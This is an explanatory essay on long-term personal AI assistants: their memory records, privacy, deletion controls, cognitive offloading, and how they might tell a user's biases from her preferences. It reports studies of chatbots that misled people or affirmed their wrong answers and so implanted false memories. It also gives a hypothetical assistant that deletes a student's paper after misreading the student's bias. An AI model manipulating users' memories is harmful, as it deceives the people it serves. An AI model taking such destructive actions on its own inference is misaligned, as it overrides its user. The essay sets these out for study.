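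Memora's scores are a poor guide to the best assistants of December 2026. The language models it tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are several releases old, and all six record-keeping systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their answers. Uddin and colleagues argue that real life would be harder than their simulation, because people often don't announce that something has changed. They may be right, but the simulated users had about 22 conversations a day and changed or withdrew nearly five facts a day, whereas Joan's record would change more slowly, though for much longer.

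### Privacy

Joan's assistant knows about her mother's death, her salary, her counselling and her quarrel with her manager, because it needs each of these for something. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, set out in 2004, explains why this is risky even if nobody steals the record. In her account, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it, not that it stays secret. Whether it fits depends on the information's subject, sender and recipient, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Joan expects her counsellor to know that she isn't sleeping, but would be horrified if her manager knew.

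An assistant that serves her for her whole life keeps information from all these settings in one place. If she asks it to draft an email explaining why she will be late on Tuesday, the record of her counselling appointment is accurate, current and highly relevant, but the assistant shouldn't mention the appointment. A check on what enters the record, like the Audit step in the General User Model, can't prevent this disclosure, because storing the appointment may have been reasonable. The assistant also has to check each time it uses the information, when the recipient is known.

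It isn't always obvious who receives the details an assistant remembers. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT may use them, such as a user's diet, to write better web searches. A search for kosher restaurants could reveal something about the user's religion to the search engine's operator.

#### What nobody told the assistant

ChatGPT's training discourages it from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*. This is a sensible default, but a system can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. Suppose Joan's record shows that she is busy every third Tuesday morning, wants the following two days kept free, and has asked for recipes with little smell. Together, these details suggest chemotherapy.

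Language models were good at this kind of inference years ago. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave several models comments that people had posted on Reddit, and asked for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Models have improved greatly since, and an assistant has far more information about a person than a few comments provide.

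Inferences also make the record harder to correct. Gaertner describes its contents as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". Joan can recognise her own words and say they are out of date. But if she reads there that she is grieving and avoids conflict, she may not know where that came from or how to dispute it.

#### Inspecting, correcting and deleting

ChatGPT users can read a summary of their record, correct it, and sometimes see which chats or emails contributed to an answer. But OpenAI says that both the summary and the list of sources may be incomplete. Joan can therefore confirm that something is in the record more easily than that it isn't.

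Removing information from ChatGPT takes several steps. Suppose Joan wants it to forget her counselling. If she chooses "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT will bring it up less but keep the source. If she deletes the chat, a separate saved note may remain, and deleting only the note leaves the chat in place. This has been the case since OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced the feature in 2024. To remove the information, she has to delete both, check her archived chats and files, and disconnect her email if the appointments are in it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and if she turns it on again, ChatGPT may learn the same things from them.

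Moving the record has become easier. In March 2026 Google released a tool for bringing memories from other assistants into Gemini. The user copies a prompt into the old assistant, then pastes the summary it writes about them into Gemini. Gaertner points out that software, not a person, wrote the text in Google's demonstration, assembling it from remarks made over months of chats. Such a summary omits the conversations the new assistant would need to check a doubtful claim. If the old assistant wrongly inferred that Joan dislikes her brother, the error looks like any other fact to the new one. The company behind the old assistant also keeps its copy of the record until Joan deletes it.

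People seem to rarely use the controls to decide what goes into the record. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Abhisek Dash and colleagues collected 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. The users may have looked at these memories and had no objection. But some of Tempo's users accepted statements about their goals without checking the evidence, so a page that lets people correct everything probably won't lead them to correct much. An assistant could instead show Joan a few statements at a time, starting with those it is about to act on. "I'm leaving Sundays free for Leeds. Is that still right?" is easier to answer than a profile of several pages is to check.

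### Does relying on a record weaken memory?

*Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, describes an experiment in which people typed trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save what they typed later recalled less of it than those who believed it would be erased. A large replication project failed to reproduce a different experiment from the same paper, about whether hard questions make people think of computers. The result about saving has held up better, but Schooler and Storm found in 2021 that it depends on people having reason to think the saving is reliable, as they would with a good assistant.

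When people remember less of what they have saved, they may have more capacity for other things. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had people study two files, one after the other, and then tested them on both. People remembered more of the second file if they had been able to save the first. So if Joan lets the assistant keep track of her appointments, she may remember more of what her patients tell her.

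The loss also depends on what people are trying to do. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of Cognitive Offloading*, had people copy patterns on a screen. Those who relied more on looking at the original worked faster but remembered less of it afterwards. This harm almost disappeared when people knew a memory test was coming, even if the experimenters had made them rely on the screen. Joan can still learn something by heart, such as an emergency dose, if she wants to. The assistant can help by asking her for the answer before showing it, and by using a forgetting curve to decide when to ask again.

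For everything else, the important measure is how well Joan and the assistant do together. Suppose she remembers 70% of her promises on her own, and relying on an assistant lowers this to 50%. If the assistant independently catches 95%, together they miss 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. That is much better than the 30% she missed before, but she misses 50% whenever the assistant is unavailable.

This calculation assumes that the assistant's errors are omissions. False entries are more dangerous, because someone who has stopped remembering can't easily spot them. Evan Risko and colleagues showed this in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (2019). People made lists of words they expected to consult later, and the experimenters secretly added a word to one of the lists. Most people didn't notice, and many came to believe it had been there all along.

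A conversation can have a similar effect. Samantha Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then asked some of them misleading questions about it. People questioned by a chatbot that affirmed their wrong answers formed more than three times as many false memories as people who were asked no questions, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a written survey. The false memories were still there a week later. In a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, people also formed more false memories after discussing an article with a chatbot that slipped in false details.

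The chatbots in these experiments misled people on purpose, but an honest assistant could do so by mistake. If its record were wrong, it could ask Joan just as confidently how her trip to Lisbon went when she had cancelled it. Over thirty years she will probably come to rely on the record for many things that nobody else witnessed. The experiments lasted a week at most, so they can't show how often this would distort her memory, but they suggest some precautions. When the facts matter, the assistant can ask what she remembers before telling her what it has recorded. It can also show her the original dated message instead of its own summary, and tell her when it only inferred an entry.

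## Describing errors of judgement

The assistant can confirm from an old email that Joan cancelled her trip to Lisbon, but to establish that she is biased, it has to compare her decisions with some standard. It also has to rule out random error, missing information, unusual tastes and shortcuts that usually work, though there is no sharp line between any of these and bias.

### Four hard cases

Joan keeps planning to save £200 at the end of the month and then spending it. This looks more like a bias towards the present than random error, because she always changes her mind in the same direction. But *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), an economic study of lending, shows that randomly varying patience can also produce such reversals. If Joan's patience varied randomly, she should sometimes plan to spend the money and then save it, but the assistant may never hear about those months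 because people are more likely to announce a plan to save than a plan to spend.

Joan estimates that her kitchen renovation will take six weeks. Her last two renovations overran, but she doesn't check the invoices. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term *planning fallacy* for the tendency to estimate from the details of a plan and neglect how long similar jobs have taken. But if Joan has forgotten the overruns, six weeks may be a reasonable estimate from what she remembers. The assistant could show her the invoices. If she then changes her estimate to twelve weeks, she mainly lacked information. If she says that this builder is different, as she said about the last two, bias is more likely.

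She also spends £2 a week on a lottery ticket, which loses money on average. She is making a mistake if she thinks her chance of winning the jackpot is one in a thousand. If she knows it is one in tens of millions and buys the ticket because she enjoys imagining the house by the sea, that is a matter of taste. But she may enjoy the daydream only while she doesn't think about the odds, and then it is hard to say whether buying the ticket is a mistake or a matter of taste.

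Joan always buys the second-cheapest of everything. This saves her hours of comparing kettles, but one winter it leads her to buy a boiler that is very expensive to run. The habit is a bias if judged by the boiler alone, but over thirty years of purchases, the time it saved her may have been worth more than the money it lost her.

### The choice of standard

Kahneman and Tversky founded the *heuristics-and-biases* school in the 1970s. They argued that people judge probabilities by mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which lead to predictable errors. In their most famous experiment, published in 1983, people read about Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination. About 85% judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. The first cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller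 is a bank teller.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that this was the wrong standard. Some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, so for them the theory doesn't apply to a single person like Linda. In ordinary English, "probable" can also mean something like "plausible". When researchers asked how many of a hundred women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, far fewer people made the error. Gigerenzer also argued that simple shortcuts can beat elaborate calculation when information is scarce, so researchers should judge a shortcut by how well it works in the situations where people use it.

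Kahneman and Tversky replied that such questions help, as they had themselves reported, but not always enough. In one of their experiments, some people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and others estimated how many would have "n" as the second-last letter. The average estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its second-last letter. This is a good reply to the claim that the errors come only from odd questions about single events, but it doesn't answer Gigerenzer's broader point that breaking a rule of logic may do no harm in practice.

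*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as something people learn to practise, and perhaps as a social norm. On this view, Joan might calculate expected values when she chooses a pension but think it rude to do so when she chooses between dinner invitations from two friends.

An assistant can avoid much of this dispute by recording the standard along with the error. For example, it could write "Joan's estimates for building work are too short, compared with completion dates" instead of "Joan is irrational about time", which doesn't identify what she is getting wrong. Kahneman, Gigerenzer and Joan would probably all accept completion dates as the standard.

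### Why random noise can't describe a bias

Noisy rationality treats every mistake as random, and β sets how reliably people avoid mistakes. Suppose Joan gets 1 point more value from saving her £200 than from spending it. The model then predicts that she will save it at least half the time, whatever the value of β.

In fact she saves in only two months out of ten. The rule can fit this only by giving spending a higher value than saving, about 1.4 points higher if β is 1. More data makes the mistake worse, because after several years of the same behaviour the system will be almost certain that she prefers to spend. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system that allows only for random error would conclude that this person likes smoking.

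The remedy is to add terms for particular kinds of error. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds such terms to a model of AI systems' choices, but the same equations could describe people. One term adds a number to the score of whatever the chooser did last time. Suppose this number is 2, β is 1, and saving is worth 1 point more to Joan than spending. If she spent the money last month, she will spend it again with probability 0.73. The model also distinguishes ordinary noise, where better options are still more likely to be chosen, from lapses, where the choice doesn't depend on how good the options are.

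### Hyperbolic discounting

A bias towards the present has a well-known formula, called *hyperbolic discounting*:

V = r ÷ (1 + k × d)

V is the value someone now places on a future reward, r is what the reward will be worth when it arrives, d is the delay, and k sets how steeply the value falls with delay. Suppose k is 1 per day. Joan can go out with friends on day 10, worth 50 points to her then, or stay in and work on a course application, worth 80 points when she finishes it on day 12.

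| When Joan compares them | Evening out | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50 ÷ 11 = 4.5 | 80 ÷ 13 = 6.2 |
| Day 7 | 50 ÷ 4 = 12.5 | 80 ÷ 6 = 13.3 |
| Day 8 | 50 ÷ 3 = 16.7 | 80 ÷ 5 = 16.0 |
| Day 10 | 50 ÷ 1 = 50 | 80 ÷ 3 = 26.7 |

Joan changes her mind between day 7 and day 8, although nothing about either option has changed.

Impatience alone doesn't cause this, since even a very impatient person can be consistent. Suppose she instead multiplied a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay. The application always arrives two days after the evening out, so on any day she would in effect compare 80 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 64.8, with 50, and choose the application. If she multiplied by 0.7, she would compare 39.2 with 50 and always choose the evening out.

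The formula also doesn't show which of Joan's rankings is the mistake. Most people would probably favor her ranking on day 0, but if she plans every week as though she needed no friends, her ranking on day 10 may have merit.

A *naive* hyperbolic discounter assumes she will go on ranking her options as she does now, so on day 0 a naive Joan expects to stay in. A *sophisticated* Joan knows she will be tempted, so she might tell her friends on day 7 that she can't come. Both versions of Joan have the same preferences and the same k, but an assistant would see them behave differently.

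### Inferring preferences from biased choices

Evans and colleagues built both types into inverse planning. Their program uses Bayes' rule to compare many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, discount rate and amount of random error, and in whether they are consistent, naive or sophisticated.

In the paper's main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she stops there instead. If she had only wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to a closer branch. So either her choices are very random or she is naive, meaning she didn't foresee that she would be tempted. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them when she passes the shop. Beth is sophisticated. She foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. An assistant that assumed Beth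 was bad at navigation might suggest the shorter route and undo her precaution.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the walker had full information and had gone to the café twice before. They rated temptation, or avoiding temptation, as the best explanation of the new route. In the second, people didn't know either fact and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that Alice preferred the farther branch or didn't know about the nearer one. The program ranked the same three explanations highest. An assistant with a long record of Joan's choices is therefore better able to recognise temptation than one that has just met her.

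The third experiment showed 50 people a walker who had chosen doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought the walker did. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is the program's confidence and the other is a share of people. If each person gave one answer, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points, twice what the paper reports, so the result is compatible with an even split. Still, about half of these people didn't simply count choices, which a system that treats every error as random would have done.

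As in the earlier test of inverse planning, the walkers have no real preferences to check against, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need a better standard than human guesses.

### When an error is informative

Biased behaviour can sometimes reveal more about what someone wants than rational behaviour. Suppose Joan receives a bonus while she has an expensive credit-card debt. If she is perfectly rational, she will pay off the debt whether she wants to travel or retire early, so the assistant can't tell from this which she wants. If she is short-sighted, she may book a flight to Lisbon instead, and the assistant learns that she wants to travel.

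Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people whose goals they knew to study how irrationality affects the inference of goals from actions. They altered the standard equation for planning in eight ways, to represent types of irrationality such as random noise, optimism, an illusion of control and hyperbolic discounting. A program that was given the type and strength of the irrationality then inferred each simulated person's goals from up to 30 actions. For seven of the eight types, at least one strength made the goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

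Another simulation had drivers merge into traffic, each with one of four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, so watching them revealed almost nothing about what they wanted. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching them reduced the uncertainty about their preferences by about as much as narrowing four equally likely possibilities to two.

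These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the program treated biased people as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess, because it assigned high probability to the wrong goals. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still worked much better than assuming random noise. This is encouraging because an assistant might know that Joan is short-sighted without knowing her k.

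The main comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, so it shows that a bias can help, but it doesn't show that Joan's does. There is some evidence that modelling biases helps with real people. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), a program that accounted for two biases in its human teachers gave them feedback that led them to teach more informatively. But the task was simple, and a teacher's goal is much clearer than most of Joan's.

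### Bounded rationality

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon instead described such behaviour as *bounded rationality*, in which people choose as well as their limited memory, time and computation allow. He thought they often *satisfice*, or stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. In a later version, *resource rationality*, the best method is the one that best balances the quality of a decision against the effort of thinking.

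Suppose quotes for Joan's kitchen are spread evenly between £10,000 and £14,000. If she gets one quote, she will pay £12,000 on average. The lowest of two quotes averages £11,333, the lowest of three £11,000 and the lowest of four £10,800. If she values the time it takes to arrange each quote at £250, the third is worth getting because it saves £333 on average, but the fourth isn't because it saves only £200. An assistant that ignored the value of her time would wrongly conclude that she regularly overpays builders by stopping at three quotes.

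The same approach can explain some apparent errors of judgement. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review for robotics researchers, cites work arguing that people have good reason to give extreme events too much weight. Someone who has time to imagine only a few outcomes should include the disasters, because overlooking one could do great harm. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) similarly concludes that people judge unfamiliar games by quickly imagining how play would go, without looking very far ahead.

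Bounded rationality and bias are rival descriptions because they make different predictions. If the assistant collects ten quotes for Joan at no effort to her, a boundedly rational Joan will take the cheapest suitable one. If she still takes the first quote, the effort of searching wasn't the reason. But almost any choice looks sensible if thinking is assumed to take enough effort, so the assistant needs an independent estimate of that effort, based on, for example, how tired or busy she is.

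### What language models assume about people

Modern assistants mostly don't use explicit equations for Joan's errors. They rely on what a language model has learned about people, which in 2024 overstated how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked several language models to predict the choices people had made in 9,831 problems involving gambles, such as a sure £5 or an even chance of £12. They compared the predictions with the choices of someone who always takes the option that pays more on average.

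People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rational rule. GPT-4o's predictions of those choices, when it reasoned step by step, had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule. Reasoning raised the correlation between its predictions and people's real choices from 0.48 to 0.61, but it moved the predictions much closer to the rational rule. When asked about monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had actually chosen.

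Liu and colleagues got similar results whether they asked for a single choice or for the proportion of people who would choose each gamble. So the forecasts probably don't look more rational than the crowd just because a forecaster who has to name one choice will name the most common one.

They then tested the reverse problem, inferring preferences from choices. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97, since people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Joan may find her assistant's account of her colleagues convincing because she makes the same mistake.

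No published study seems to have repeated the gamble test on newer models. The closest is *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), which used a game where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever is closest to a given fraction of the average. If the fraction is two-thirds and you expect an average of 50, you should pick 33. If you expect others to work that out, you should pick 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. Students averaged 36.7 when the fraction was two-thirds and 27.1 when it was a half.

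All five language models picked lower numbers than the students in both versions, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than people do. But the best pick against these students is also below the students' average. A fairer measure is each model's pick divided by the fraction, which gives the average at which that pick would have been right.

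| | Average implied, two-thirds game | Average implied, half game |
|---|---|---|
| Real students | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.4 | 39.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.3 | 18.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.2 | 4.0 |

By this measure, Llama greatly overestimated the students and Gemini moderately overestimated them, but the GPT models underestimated them in the half game. The instructions also told each model that it had the same abilities as its opponents, so these numbers reflect both how the models predicted students' behavior and how they imitated a student.

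More recent evidence also suggests that models are poor at representing human limits. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), two Gemini models playing schoolchildren in a reading test scored almost perfectly, and the more capable 3.7 Flash showed even less of the natural variation between pupils. By contrast, *SimBench* (2025) found that across 45 models and 20 datasets, larger models were better at predicting how groups of people respond, though even the best had limited ability.

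Models can also infer preferences that people don't have. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a test in which people had chosen 28 "Tenits" over 26 "Tanas", both invented currencies. It reports that ChatGPT-4o inferred a preference for Tenits every time, although people may simply have taken the larger number.

Other studies test whether models share human biases, which is a different question, because an assistant doesn't have to share Joan's biases to predict them. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, found that GPT-5's own knowledge didn't distort its judgement of what someone else believed, though people often make this error. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models with built-in reasoning tend to maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that advanced models were more human-like in tasks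 about preferences and more rational in tasks about beliefs.

### Centaur

Another approach is to train a language model on what people actually choose. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on ordinary English descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices.

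Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants it hadn't seen. It predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score corresponds to assigning a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, against 57% for the specialised models. It also did well on some kinds of task that the researchers had deliberately left out of its training, including logical reasoning.

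*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that predicting someone's next choice from their previous ones is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time for 50 rounds, then they swap. People usually notice and switch after a few rounds. A program that always predicts "same as last time" will be right about most of their choices, but if it plays by itself, it will never switch. Centaur predicted people's choices in this task well, but when it played alone, it switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all.

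Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, in a different slot-machine task, and found that it scored about as well as people and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but found that Centaur didn't explore more when it had more rounds left, which is the effect the task's designers wanted to measure. So a model can match people's scores without making choices the way they do.

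Bowers (2025) reports that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly and could respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to, which no human can do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it doesn't properly understand the instructions for its tasks. An outside researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* considered their argument a serious challenge but not a refutation, since Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the original text. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without explaining it, because it proposes no mechanism of thought.

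Centaur can still be useful to psychologists. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran them on participants simulated by Centaur, and developed theories from the results. Some of these theories also held up on ten experiments with real people.

The lack of a mechanism matters more for Joan's assistant than it would for a weather forecast. Centaur is trained to predict what people choose, whether or not they regret the choice. A similar system could learn to predict almost perfectly that Joan will spend her £200 again next month, which would help with her budget. But it would make the same prediction for someone who was trying to save the money as for someone who had never wanted to.

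## Telling a bias from a preference

At 41, Joan asks her assistant to remind her about the gym every Tuesday evening, and then dismisses the reminder fifty times in a row. She may prefer an evening on the sofa and have set up the reminder out of guilt, or she may want to get fit and keep failing to go. If she prefers the sofa, the assistant should offer to stop the reminders, but if she wants to get fit, she might welcome more help. More dismissals won't show which explanation is right, because we would expect her to dismiss the next reminder either way.

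### Why behaviour isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can by itself show whether a choice reflects a bias or a preference.

They assume that behaviour results from what a person wants and how that person plans. They represent the wants with a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome. The *planner* is whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias, habit and limitation.

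The assistant sees only the resulting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that it already knows what Joan would do in every possible situation, so it can't learn anything more by watching her.

But many combinations of wants and planner produce the same behaviour:

| What Joan wants | How she plans | What she does on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| The sofa | Picks the best option | Stays in |
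| The gym | Picks the worst option | Stays in |
| Nothing in particular | Stays in whatever she wants | Stays in |

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner could ignore what the person wants and always produce the behaviour the assistant observed. Such a planner is compatible with every possible set of wants.

Reversing both the wants and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged. In the formula for noisy rationality, behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the value of each action. A β of 2 and a value of 3 give 6, and so do −2 and −3. A system that allowed a negative β could therefore conclude that Joan had spent her life systematically choosing what she doesn't want.

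Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Joan's behaviour. One that adds only "she wants to do whatever she does" is hardly longer than that minimum, and reversing the true explanation adds little more than two minus signs. The true explanation is probably much longer than the minimum, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the bad explanations are about as short as any, given a reasonable programming language, but the claim that the true explanation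 is longer is a plausible conjecture.

So an assistant seems to need some assumptions about what people want or how they plan that it can't get from behaviour alone, but these assumptions can be uncontroversial. If Joan refuses a pay rise, the assistant can conclude that she wasn't moving to save money by assuming only that she doesn't usually turn down what she wants, which hardly anyone would dispute. The same assumption rules out the possibility that she pursues everything she hates.

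It doesn't settle what she wants on Tuesdays, though, because she could be a sensible person who likes the sofa or a mostly sensible person who gives in to it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which sensible reasoning could lead from either of two opposite desires to the same action. A poker player with a strong hand matches a confident opponent's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards will probably win. Or she may be trying to seduce him and want to flatter him by losing, having concluded from his confidence that he will win. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which, but an assistant can't inspect Joan's.

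### Where the assumptions could come from

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn purely from observation. An assistant could use these assumptions, and language models have presumably absorbed many of them from human writing. But people also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Joan's mother and her gym instructor could easily draw different conclusions from the same fifty dismissals.

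The assistant could also ask Joan. Her answer is often the best evidence available, but speaking is behaviour too, and to interpret it the assistant has to assume that she usually means what she says. That assumption is less reliable for exercise than for lunch, because people often say they want to exercise when they only think they should. The order of the questions can also change how people describe their values.

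Another approach is to assume the form of a bias and learn its strength, as Evans and colleagues did with temptation. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, do this for attention. A driver who passes very close to a parked car may not mind the risk, or may not have noticed the car. Their method assumes a model of how attention affects planning and estimates a driver's attentional biases from the driving. They tested it on simulated drivers in real traffic situations and have not yet shown that it can find the biases of human drivers.

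Assuming the wrong form of bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the paper would take, but an assistant that assumed the student overvalued immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

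### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a neural network learn how people plan. They simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative value. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type also had a version that made random errors, which brought the total to twelve. The network had to infer what each square was worth to the person, and the researchers measured how much of the possible reward someone would get by acting on its answers.

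| What the program assumed or learned | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner from cases where it knew the person's wants | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner with no such help | 2.6% |

Learning people's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the program had help. Without help, it learned almost nothing about what people wanted, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Yet the version without help was the best at predicting what people would do. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. A company that chose between user models by how well they predicted Joan's next action could therefore pick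 the one that represented her goals least accurately.

Shah and colleagues seem too pessimistic in concluding that the imprecision of their neural network outweighed the benefit of learning biases. An exact planning program that assumed people planned almost perfectly beat the learned versions on every biased type that made no random errors. But it got only 9% of the possible reward for some of the types that made random errors, and it averaged 72% across all twelve types.

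The task also made most biases fairly harmless. The researchers suspect that assuming perfect planning worked well because even biased people usually reached the best square eventually, which was enough to identify it. Joan's case differs if the gym is her best square, because she never reaches it.

An assistant could use the version that learns from known wants, since it can safely assume that Joan wants to catch her trains and get her doses right. But Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way across tasks, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. The assistant may learn very little about how Joan plans her Tuesday evenings from her punctuality at stations.

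### Why engagement can mislead

Suppose Joan spends those evenings watching short videos. The company that supplies the videos may conclude from her long sessions that she enjoys them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the company to a party host who sees a guest finish the crisps and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away, though they would have been happy with more salad.

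In their model, a reflective part of Joan decides whether to open the app and when she has had enough, but an impulsive part can keep her watching. After each video, she still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the video is so moreish that she starts the next one automatically, whether she wants it or not. Each video is worth v to her while she is still interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W to her elsewhere. On average:

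videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit to Joan = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

In the first formula, 1 ÷ (1 − q) is the number of videos she wants and p ÷ (1 − p) is the number she watches after that. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1:

| Videos on offer | She wants | Extra | Total | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More interesting (q = 0.89, p = 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
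| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

Joan watches nine videos whether the selection is more interesting or more moreish, so a company that only counts videos can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making the videos more moreish, she watches more until p reaches about 0.91, when the app is no longer worth opening and she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit. But moreish videos can also be more valuable, in which case some moreishness is good for her.

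The company in this model sincerely wants to benefit its users, so removing the profit motive from Joan's assistant wouldn't solve the problem. There is also some evidence that engagement on real platforms is a misleading measure of what users prefer. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* and found that users didn't prefer the political tweets that its engagement-based ranking selected for them.

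Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective part's preferences as the person's real ones. Their model therefore shows how engagement misleads if reflective Joan is right about her evenings, but it can't show that she is right or that she has the authority to decide the matter.

### People who are still learning

Joan has been to a gym only twice, so she may not know yet whether she likes it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about people who are still finding out what they like. Its example is someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The early choices come from curiosity, so an assistant would be wrong to treat them as preferences or as errors.

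What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns. Suppose we know only that, over time, the person's average choice becomes almost as good as always choosing their favourite. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by guessing that the favourite is whatever they chose last. But it can't work out the rest of their ranking. Someone who watches a thriller every night may hate every other genre or like them all equally.

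The observer can learn much more about someone who chooses by noisy rationality while learning what they like. If β is 1 and they choose thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, they value thrillers about 0.7 points above comedies and comedies about 1.1 points above documentaries. (These are the natural logarithms of 60 ÷ 30 and 30 ÷ 10.) Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove limits on this method's error, which shrinks on average as the observer sees more choices, provided that no option is too rare. They only conjecture about some other measures, such as how good the observer's choices for that person would be.

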